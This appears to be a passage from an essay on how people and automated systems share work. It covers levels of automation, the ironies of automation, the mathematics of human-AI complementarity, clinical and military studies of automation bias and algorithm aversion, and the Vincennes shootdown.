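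These few studies are too small to rule out a takeover problem among professionals, since they could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, they make the 2014 averages a poor basis for predicting how a radiologist or a targeting officer will cope.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the levels help designers. Several airlines wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit a single scale. Setting a level for each stage partly solves this problem, but four stages still can't describe every combination in a system with enough separate functions.

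### The work left for people

Three decades before the meta-analysis, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's short paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argued against automating whatever can be automated. Bainbridge wrote that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

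Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, summarise two further ironies. The more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator becomes, because she is needed when the system fails. The second is that a company installs a machine because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine's work. The 18th Airborne Corps is close to this position, because its targeting staff are now too few to check the software by redoing its work.

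Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder, a point from Bainbridge that Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) repeats. If software cleared all the plainly normal mammograms, the radiologist would be left with the doubtful ones. She would read fewer scans, but each would take longer on average, so a manager who cut her hours in proportion to the number of scans would leave her short of time. She might also lose skill, as pilots can when they rely on an autopilot.

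Fitts's report had already urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. It explained that an air traffic controller cannot decide sensibly in an emergency without having understood the traffic for some time beforehand. De Winter and Dodou observe that people cite the report far more often than they read it.

### The substitution objection

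Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected function allocation altogether. MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists like Fitts's. Dekker and Woods argued that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, whereas such methods assume that a machine can take over a step without changing the rest of the job. In their view, a designer who asks only who does what will miss automation's main effects.

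Official definitions of automation often assume that a function stays the same when a machine takes it over, an assumption that critics attack. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design standard, for example, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform.

Hollnagel and Dekker take a counterexample from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods, in which a hospital introduced a computerised monitor for patients undergoing heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the anaesthesia team needed a display that the machine did not offer by default. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and brought up that window, which staff came to call the "normal" screen. The hospital had automated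 the information acquisition stage, but it had also created a setup job that nobody had planned for.

The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a more serious example. Boeing added software that could push the nose down, partly so that the aircraft would handle like earlier models and pilots would need no new training. Pilots did not know the software existed, and no one had prepared them for the new task it created, which was to recognise and counter an unexpected dive.

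These cases seriously weaken Fitts's method, but they weaken the model of stages and levels less. Parasuraman and colleagues had already written that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. They wanted designers to judge each proposed level by its effects on people, including their workload, situation awareness, skills and any tendency to stop checking the machine. A designer who had done this before installing the anaesthesia monitor might have discovered the setup work by watching a team rehearse with it.

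De Winter and Dodou reply more practically that theories about how people and machines should cooperate are hard to test and don't help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together", but a hospital installing screening software still has to decide whether the radiologist sees the software's rating and who can overrule it. Otherwise, the manufacturer's default settings will apply. The objection is therefore strongest as an argument for studying how the work changes once a system is in use, and revising the allocation afterwards.

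### Allocation that changes during the task

Another reply is that designers have been wrong to fix the division of work between person and machine in advance. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's drawbacks to this practice. Adaptive allocation changes the division during the task, in response to the situation, the person's performance or signs of overload. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, trace the history of the idea, including attempts to classify an operator's mental state at work.

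In a targeting cell, for example, analysts might classify every vehicle themselves on a quiet morning, and software might take over the clear cases once the queue passed fifty. This would keep the analysts in practice and the queue manageable. But the software would do the most work when the analysts had the least time to check it. The analysts would also have to keep track of who was classifying what, since a vehicle might go unexamined if the software left it to them and they assumed the software had classified it.

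Some designers avoid such confusion by letting the person decide when tasks move between human and machine. The National Academies committee cites work at NASA in which operator-directed interfaces for reallocating tasks are one of three requirements for teaming, along with two-way communication about goals and transparency about what the automation is doing and why. Leaving reallocation to the operator keeps authority clear but adds a decision for someone who may already be too busy.

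Language-model agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, can be left to decide when control passes between machine and person. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents involve a person when the person is better placed to do the job. An agent and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the pair succeeded if either figure reached the target within ten turns. On each turn the agent could move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The researchers varied only the starting positions, making the person's route two steps shorter than the agent's, the same length, or two steps longer.

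Three of the four models almost always moved their own figure first when the person had no advantage. When the person's route was shorter, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games, and Command A+ did so in 77.5%. Command R, a 2024 model that solved only 22% of similar mazes alone, involved the person in 42.5% of games when the person was closer and in 55% when the routes were equal. Counting how often an agent consults people would have been misleading, because the weakest model consulted them often but at the wrong times.

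The first three models adjusted the allocation sensibly, though they still took the first move in roughly a fifth of the games where the person was closer. No model opened a game by giving the person a free choice of direction. Four of the researchers played the human side in all 480 games, so the results are limited to these models in this maze and give little evidence of how other people would fare with them.

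The maze also made the person's advantage unusually easy to detect. The agent had the full map and both positions, while the person saw only the nearby passages, so the agent could work out who was closer by counting steps. A doctor's advantage over software is often information the software has no record of, such as a remark the patient made on the way into the room, so the software cannot calculate the value of that information.

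## When a human-AI pair beats its better member

A doctor and a machine judging the same case will sometimes disagree, and the pair must then choose one answer. Whether the pair beats its better member depends on how often the two disagree and how often they choose correctly when they do.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, trace the idea of complementarity to work by Bansal and colleagues in 2021 and write it as an inequality:

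L(pair) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

L is the average loss, or penalty for errors, over a set of cases with known answers. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0, L is the error rate, and the pair beats its better member only if it makes fewer errors.

### The test for a yes-or-no question

Suppose the question is whether a scan shows cancer. If the doctor and the AI agree, assume that the pair keeps their shared answer. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. Let q be the share of disagreements that the pair settles correctly. Then

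pair accuracy = P(both right) + q × P(exactly one right)

The AI's accuracy alone is P(both right) + P(only the AI right). Both expressions contain P(both right), so the pair beats the AI only if

q > P(only the AI right) / P(exactly one right)

The pair beats the human only if q exceeds the share of disagreements in which only the human is right. Complementarity requires q to exceed both thresholds. The table shows two invented sets of 100 cases. The human gets 80 right in each, while the AI gets 85 right in one and 95 in the other.

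| | AI gets 85 right | AI gets 95 right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 77 |
| Only the human right | 10 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 18 |
| Neither right | 5 | 2 |
| q needed to beat the human | 10/25 = 40% | 3/21 = 14% |
| q needed to beat the AI | 15/25 = 60% | 18/21 = 86% |
| Pair's score if q is 100% | 95 | 98 |

A doctor who settles 70% of disagreements correctly would get 87.5 cases right with the weaker AI, more than either would alone. With the stronger AI she would get 91.7 right, but that AI alone would get 95. A better AI can therefore improve the pair's results yet leave the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

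Augmentation is much easier to achieve. If the doctor and the weaker AI settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair would get 82.5 cases right, more than the doctor alone, without any skill at telling who was right. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* argues that when people did better with AI in published experiments, it was often mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were, so they could have improved just by always following it.

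The bar for beating the better member also equals 50% plus the accuracy gap divided by twice the share of cases in dispute. For the weaker AI, this is 50% + 5/50, or 60%. The bar rises with the accuracy gap and falls as disagreement becomes more frequent.

The formula needs more terms when there are three or more possible answers. Two doctors choosing among ten diagnoses can pick different wrong ones, and discussion may lead them to a diagnosis that neither had proposed.

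### Errors in common

How often a human and an AI disagree depends on how much their errors overlap, even when their accuracies are fixed. Suppose the human is right on 80 of 100 cases and the AI on 85. If they never err on the same case, they disagree on 35 cases. A referee choosing between their answers must then be right on more than 20 of those 35 (57%) to beat the AI alone, and a perfect referee could get all 100 cases right. If the human instead misses every case the AI misses, they disagree on only five cases and the AI is right on all five, so even a perfect referee gains nothing from the human's answers.

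Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this overlap on 4,800 images of things such as cats, boats and ovens, with visual noise added to make them harder to recognise. People chose a label and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The machines were convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, which gave a probability for every label. A statistical model then combined the answers of two judges at a time, so no person had to decide which judge to trust.

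The model gives each judge a hidden score for every label and estimates how strongly the two judges' scores rise and fall together. This correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Pairs of a person and a machine usually did best, because their errors were the most independent.

The accuracy of a mixed pair rises with a quantity r:

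r = (1/σ) × √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ·a_H·a_M) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here a_H and a_M measure how well the human and the machine separate the right label from the wrong ones, σ is the noise in their scores, and ρ is the correlation. The equivalent quantity for a judge working alone is a/σ. Combining two judges that each have a value of 1 raises it to 1.20 at a correlation of 0.4, but only to 1.08 at 0.7.

The same equation shows when a weaker judge is useless. At a correlation of 0.4, a person who separates the labels 0.4 times as well as the machine adds nothing, even if a statistical model combines their answers perfectly. Steyvers and colleagues saw a similar limit on what a machine can add. AlexNet, the weakest network they discussed, was not always a better partner for a person than another person was.

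Steyvers and colleagues counted a human-machine pair as complementary only if it beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. European breast screening already uses two radiologists, so a programme that replaces one with software needs to know whether the new pair beats the old one, not just whether it beats a single radiologist.

Two people together did better than one because the model favoured the answer of whoever was more confident. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts this method to language models and derives the machine's confidence from perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the language model.

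### Private information and double counting

Errors are more likely to differ when the two members have different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, probably too low to start treatment. If they draw on independent evidence and both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83.1%.

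Now suppose the AI sees only the X-ray the doctor saw and always reaches her conclusion. Its flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who took the flag as independent confirmation would believe the chance was 83.1% and might treat a healthy patient. Treating two sources as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI advice into two parts:

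gain from AI = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly

Accurate advice can leave a real user worse off than no advice. This happens when the extra error the user makes, compared with an ideal user, is larger than the improvement an ideal user would get from the advice. It cannot happen to an ideal user, who could always ignore the AI.

In their model, both members collect clues from a common pool, and the overlap is the fraction of the AI's clues that the human already has. In a simple invented case, each clue is an independent, noisy measurement of a tumour's size, and the average squared error from n clues is 1/n. The doctor has 12 clues, including three-quarters of the AI's. She weights the AI's estimate by its number of clues, as if all were new, so she counts the shared ones twice.

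| AI's clues | New to the doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Ideal use of both | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.077 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.066 |

With the weakest AI, one new clue could cut the doctor's error to 0.077, but double counting raises it to 0.086, so she would do better without the AI's advice. When the AI has eight clues, it adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting, and the pair beats both members. When the AI has 16, it has every clue the doctor has and four more, so her input can only add error.

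Amin and colleagues find the same sequence whenever overlap is moderate. If overlap is low, even a doctor who neglects correlation gains from a weak AI. If overlap is very high, AI assistance is never the best option, and the best option switches directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins in all three situations if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This follows because, in the model, a better AI collects more clues from the same pool, so the overlap stays roughly constant and the doctor's private clues matter less and less. They accept that overlap can change when a system gains new sensors or when people change what they pay attention to. For example, a doctor who spends less time reading scans and more time talking to patients might collect more clues that the AI lacks.

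### Why no simple rule is safe

If a hospital tries to avoid double counting by replacing the doctor's judgment about whom to trust with a fixed rule, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whoever is more confident, the pair may do worse than even its less accurate member. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that this will happen for some mix of cases unless the rule follows the same member every time, except possibly when the other is completely certain. They assume that both members are calibrated, so that 80% of the patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of illness are ill.

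An invented group of 100 patients shows how two well-calibrated judges can combine badly.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 30% | 30% | 15 |

The doctor gives 50 patients an 80% chance of illness, and 40 of them are ill. She gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 are ill, so her estimates are perfectly calibrated. The AI's estimates are also perfectly calibrated. If each diagnoses illness whenever the estimate is above 50%, each diagnoses 75 of the 100 patients correctly.

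In every disagreement, one member estimates an 80% chance of illness and the other 30%. Because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is, following the more confident member leads to a diagnosis of illness. Averaging the estimates gives 55%, which leads to the same diagnosis. Both rules give the wrong diagnosis for all 20 disputed patients and the right one for only 65 of the 100, fewer than either member alone. In the earlier formula, q is zero.

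The opposite rule, siding with the lower estimate, would score 85 here but would do badly in a group where the disputed patients were ill. We can't choose between the rules from the estimates alone, because calibration measures how often the doctor is right across all the cases where she estimates 80%, and that rate may differ in the cases where the AI estimates 30%.

The exception for certainty suggests one safe design, in which one member decides every case and the other overrules only obvious errors. The second member must be both certain and correct when overruling the first. A calibrated confidence of 95% is not enough, because the second member may be right much less often than that when the first disagrees.

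Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. The first is for the members' errors to be independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and a machine. The second is to collect data on both members' judgments of the same cases and learn whom to follow when. Steyvers and colleagues did the second, fitting their model to images with known labels. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a rule that fails in an invented population may work well in a real clinic. To find out, the clinic needs records of the cases where its clinicians and the AI disagreed.

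Such records are useful only if each member is better at some kind of case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) summarises 2022 work by Donahue and colleagues, who divide cases into types and assume that the pair's error rate on each type lies between those of its members. Under that assumption, complementarity is impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type, or if neither member's error rate varies from type to type.

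### Corrections in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, restate the test in terms of corrections, without assuming anything about how people or machines reach their answers. Human correction holds if the person is right more often than wrong when the two disagree and the final decision follows the person. Algorithmic correction holds if the AI is right more often than wrong when they disagree and the final decision follows the AI. If the pair always keeps any answer its members agree on, it achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is also the more accurate member, human correction alone determines whether the pair achieves it.

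This restates the condition on q. When the AI gets 95 of 100 cases right, the human alone is right in three. Even if she corrects the AI in all three, the pair beats it only if she wrongly overrules it in no more than two of the 18 cases where only the AI was right.

People occasionally abandon an answer that they and the AI share, and Campagner and colleagues extend the result to cover this. They take the number of wrong shared answers that the pair abandoned, subtract the number of correct ones it abandoned, and add the difference to the balance of corrections.

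They then applied the test to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The last two columns of the table show q and the level it had to exceed, both calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | q | q needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 55% | 68% |
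| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 52% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% | 68% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 69% | 58% |

All seven pairs did better than the doctor alone, but only three also did better than the AI alone. In those three, the doctor was slightly or moderately more accurate than the AI. The large gain on spinal X-rays comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so it may not hold elsewhere. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, and doctors may treat a simulation differently from a product they use every day.

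Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four studies a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest algorithm aversion instead, because doctors caught the AI's errors well but ignored too much of its good advice. In the knee study, doctors kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where only they were right, but also in 238 of the 284 cases where only the AI was right. In all four studies, doctors rejected correct advice more than five times as often as they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

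### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence on how often pairs beat their better member comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The researchers searched three databases for experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects.

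Hedges' g makes results comparable across tasks with different scoring systems by dividing the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than their better member alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but considerably better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74).

| Comparison with the better member | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
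|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better than the AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the human alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, pairs did worse than their better member on tasks that required a choice between set options, as most diagnoses and target nominations do. They did better than that member when creating text or images, though the 34 effects for such tasks were too few to rule out an average of zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets a machine fill in routine parts, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

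Whether the person or the AI was better at the task had a larger effect. Pairs usually outperformed both members when the person was better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. For example, in a study by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI got 73% right on each of two tasks. People identifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score.

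Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but part of the difference doesn't depend on that skill. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. If that person is better than the AI, she matches the better member even when she ignores it, and accepting good advice can then take the pair higher. If the AI is better, ignoring it makes the pair do worse than the AI alone.

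Explanations of the AI's answer, displays of its confidence, and the type of participant made no significant difference on average. Some explanations may still help, since the average covers both good and bad designs, but the result is evidence against expecting an explanation alone to produce complementarity.

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. Their average g was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they do not show whether dividing the work this way helps.

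The results varied widely, and by a standard measure 97.7% of the variation between effects came from real differences rather than chance. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular system. The experiments also overrepresent decision tasks, which produced about 85% of the effects according to an earlier version of the paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. Publication bias is a less likely explanation for the overall loss, because journals would probably have favoured experiments in which collaboration worked.

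The search ended in June 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate the most capable language models and often used simple classifiers. Newer systems could make better partners if they discuss a case well or supply information that people lack. But where they have also overtaken people at a task, the pair has to outperform the improved AI to show a gain, so better AI alone is no reason to expect the average loss to disappear.

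### Clinicians using AI

A later meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues covered 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, it found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams beat both members less often than expected. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a hospital consultant's opinion article in the Hindustan Times, gives figures for an analysis of 52 studies, probably the same one. In that analysis, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both members, and some did worse.

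These results agree with the general pattern in the earlier experiments, but the two analyses aren't directly comparable. The seven-point gain measures augmentation, and the share of teams that beat both members would be the same whether the other teams missed the AI's score by half a point or by 20 points.

Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI handled the case in turn. This may be because working together helps people weigh the evidence, or because researchers chose different arrangements for different tasks. Individual trials are a better guide to the effect of timing because they hold the task constant.

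### Is complementarity the right measure?

Comparing accuracy can be misleading when one answer is rare. In the screening example at the start, 80 of 10,000 women had cancer, and the readers made the right decision for 9,830 women, or 98.3%. A programme that recalled nobody would be right for 9,920, or 99.2%, and would miss every cancer. The inequality for complementarity can account for this if the loss weights some errors more heavily than others. If a missed cancer counts as much as 50 false alarms, the readers' total loss is 1,150, and the total loss from recalling nobody is 4,000. But someone has to choose that weight, and a different one can change which arrangement has the lower loss.

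Ferrario and colleagues raise four broader objections. Complementarity lacks a theory of how interaction produces the gain. Researchers can measure it only once they know the right answers, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her. It covers only relative accuracy, leaving out fairness, accountability and absolute performance. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time, training and effort needed to achieve it.

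The most serious objection for anyone choosing a system is that complementarity measures only relative accuracy. A patient would prefer a pair that is right 94% of the time to one that is right 58% of the time. Yet the first pair fails to achieve complementarity if the AI alone is right 95% of the time, and the second achieves it if its members alone are right 55% and 52% of the time. An overall gain in accuracy can also hide a loss for a minority of patients.

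*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance, paying less attention to patient outcomes. A human-AI pair can read scans better than either could alone without helping patients live longer, for instance if the extra abnormalities it finds are harmless.

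In his separate paper on the mathematics, Ferrario considers a much stricter benchmark, which compares the pair with whichever member did better on each case. In the first worked example, at least one member was right on 95 cases, so the benchmark is 95, whereas the usual definition requires more than 85. A pair that chooses between its members' answers can equal 95 but never exceed it, so it can never be complementary by this standard. The benchmark is useful as a ceiling because it shows how much the pair could gain from a better way of settling disagreements. It is less useful as a test for a hospital, which can use the AI alone but has no way of always knowing which member is right.

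Ferrario and colleagues propose keeping complementarity but giving it a smaller role. They draw on computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a computer-assisted result if the process behind it is reliable. A record of complementarity would be one piece of evidence that a particular way of combining doctor and AI is reliable. Other evidence would include whether performance holds up after software updates, whether the task measures what it should, and whether the people involved are competent and properly governed. They also propose a reporting checklist and measures of "efficient complementarity", which weigh the gain against the effort required.

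The proposal deals well with cost and with values that accuracy doesn't measure. It only partly solves the timing problem. A good record supports trust in the process, but a patient can't know from it whether her case is one of the disagreements the pair will settle wrongly. Complementarity is also weak evidence of reliability unless the report gives the pair's absolute accuracy, as the comparison between 58% and 94% shows.

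Even good evidence of complementarity can go out of date. If a manufacturer's update raised the AI in the worked example from 85 to 95, a doctor who settled 70% of disagreements correctly would go from improving on the AI's results to making them worse, without any change in her skill. The hospital would notice only if it measured the doctor, the AI and the pair again.

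## Over-reliance and under-reliance on machine advice

When a doctor and a machine disagree, she can go wrong through automation bias or algorithm aversion, depending on which of them is right.

| | Person switches to the machine's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Machine wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person follows wrong advice, and an error of omission when a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. Errors of omission do not fit in the table because the person never sees a disagreement. If software labels a mammogram normal and the radiologist glances at it and agrees, they may both miss a cancer. A hospital that reviews only the cases where doctors overruled the software will not find that mistake.

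Algorithm aversion gets less attention than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that this is partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. But ignoring good advice can do as much damage as following bad advice, and it did more in four of the seven diagnostic studies in the previous section.

### How a reliable machine affects vigilance

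The more reliable a machine is, the less reason people have to check it, since checking takes time and nearly always confirms the machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate machine can be safer even if its reviewer becomes less alert. Suppose that software gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong and an alert reviewer catches 80% of those errors, so 10 get through. A better version gets only 10 wrong, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches 30%, so seven get through. The danger is that managers still assume she catches 80% when they decide to use the software on harder cases.

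In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, recalls that a general asked his laboratory in 2004 how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at sustained monitoring, and that expecting them to supervise a complex automated system reliably is often unreasonable. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly says that in hospitals, keeping a human in the loop works only if people review AI output consistently, which they don't always do. Staff who review targets quickly have even less time to notice an error.

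### Cadets, the public and enemy aircraft

The most direct evidence on how future officers handle machine advice comes from an experiment on aircraft identification. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some of the features obscured. In most test rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from what they thought was either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

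Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, first ran the task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the strongest AI background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. The result for the group with the strongest background calls for some caution, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered the factual questions about AI correctly. A strong "AI background" in this survey therefore mostly meant being familiar with AI and using it.

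Kahn and colleagues then gave the task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They calculated error rates from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

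| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, a statistically significant difference. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often. Kahn and colleagues had expected the cadets to reject it less often, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not also make them more willing to accept good advice.

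Each of these percentages is a share of all the rounds counted, whether the advice was right or wrong, so 3.9% is not the chance that a cadet will follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues estimated that chance by fitting a statistical model only to rounds with wrong advice. It was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, and each person did five easier rounds, so about 1,560 public rounds and 524 cadet rounds should have included AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The published totals are about the same, at 1,592 and 516. If they include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant,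 then a participant who kept a correct first answer would count as having rejected right advice. The true rate of algorithm aversion could be far below 44%, and the two groups could differ in ways the table doesn't show.

The result for automation bias is more solid, but military training is not the only possible explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% of answers correct, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The difference in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

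The surveys also took place at different times, the public's in 2022 and the cadets' in May 2025, after chatbots had become far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of people's first answers, but their willingness to change them may depend on what they think of AI. West Point also selects its students, so cadets may have differed from other young people before any training.

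The experiment could not test errors of omission, because the cadets always gave a first answer before any advice came, and those who received no advice could not revise their answers. A targeting officer makes an error of omission if, for example, he never looks at a road because the software flagged nothing there.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians would follow incorrect advice from a language model. The researchers recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as well as their usual reference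 sources. Half the doctors had access to the model's unaltered recommendations, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

Three assessors scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctor's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the whole difference in scores came from the three altered cases, the unadjusted difference on those cases averaged about 23 points.

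Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have had the same effect. A doctor may also reach a wrong diagnosis after reading a false statement in a textbook or hearing one from a senior colleague, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial can't resolve this objection because its protocol, *Trust or Verify*, specified only two groups. A third group given the same errors by a human source would have shown whether doctors trust machines more than people.

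The aircraft experiment gives the objection some support. Cadets and the young members of the public changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. In the full sample of 9,000, however, people were more willing to change their answers for the AI, and the difference was statistically significant. These figures also cover every change of answer, not only those that followed wrong advice.

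The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Doctors in the control group had good advice for all six cases, so a doctor who ignored the flawed recommendations would have avoided being misled but would still have lacked help that the control group had. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. It does not show that doctors with an unreliable AI do worse than doctors with none.

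A wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much whether or not the doctor would have believed a colleague who made the same mistake. That question matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors defer to machines in particular, they need to learn how machines fail, but a course about AI will miss much of the problem if they defer to any confident source.

### Vincennes and Patriot

Two mistaken shootdowns are often used as examples of over-reliance and under-reliance. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. All 290 people on board died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified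 the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

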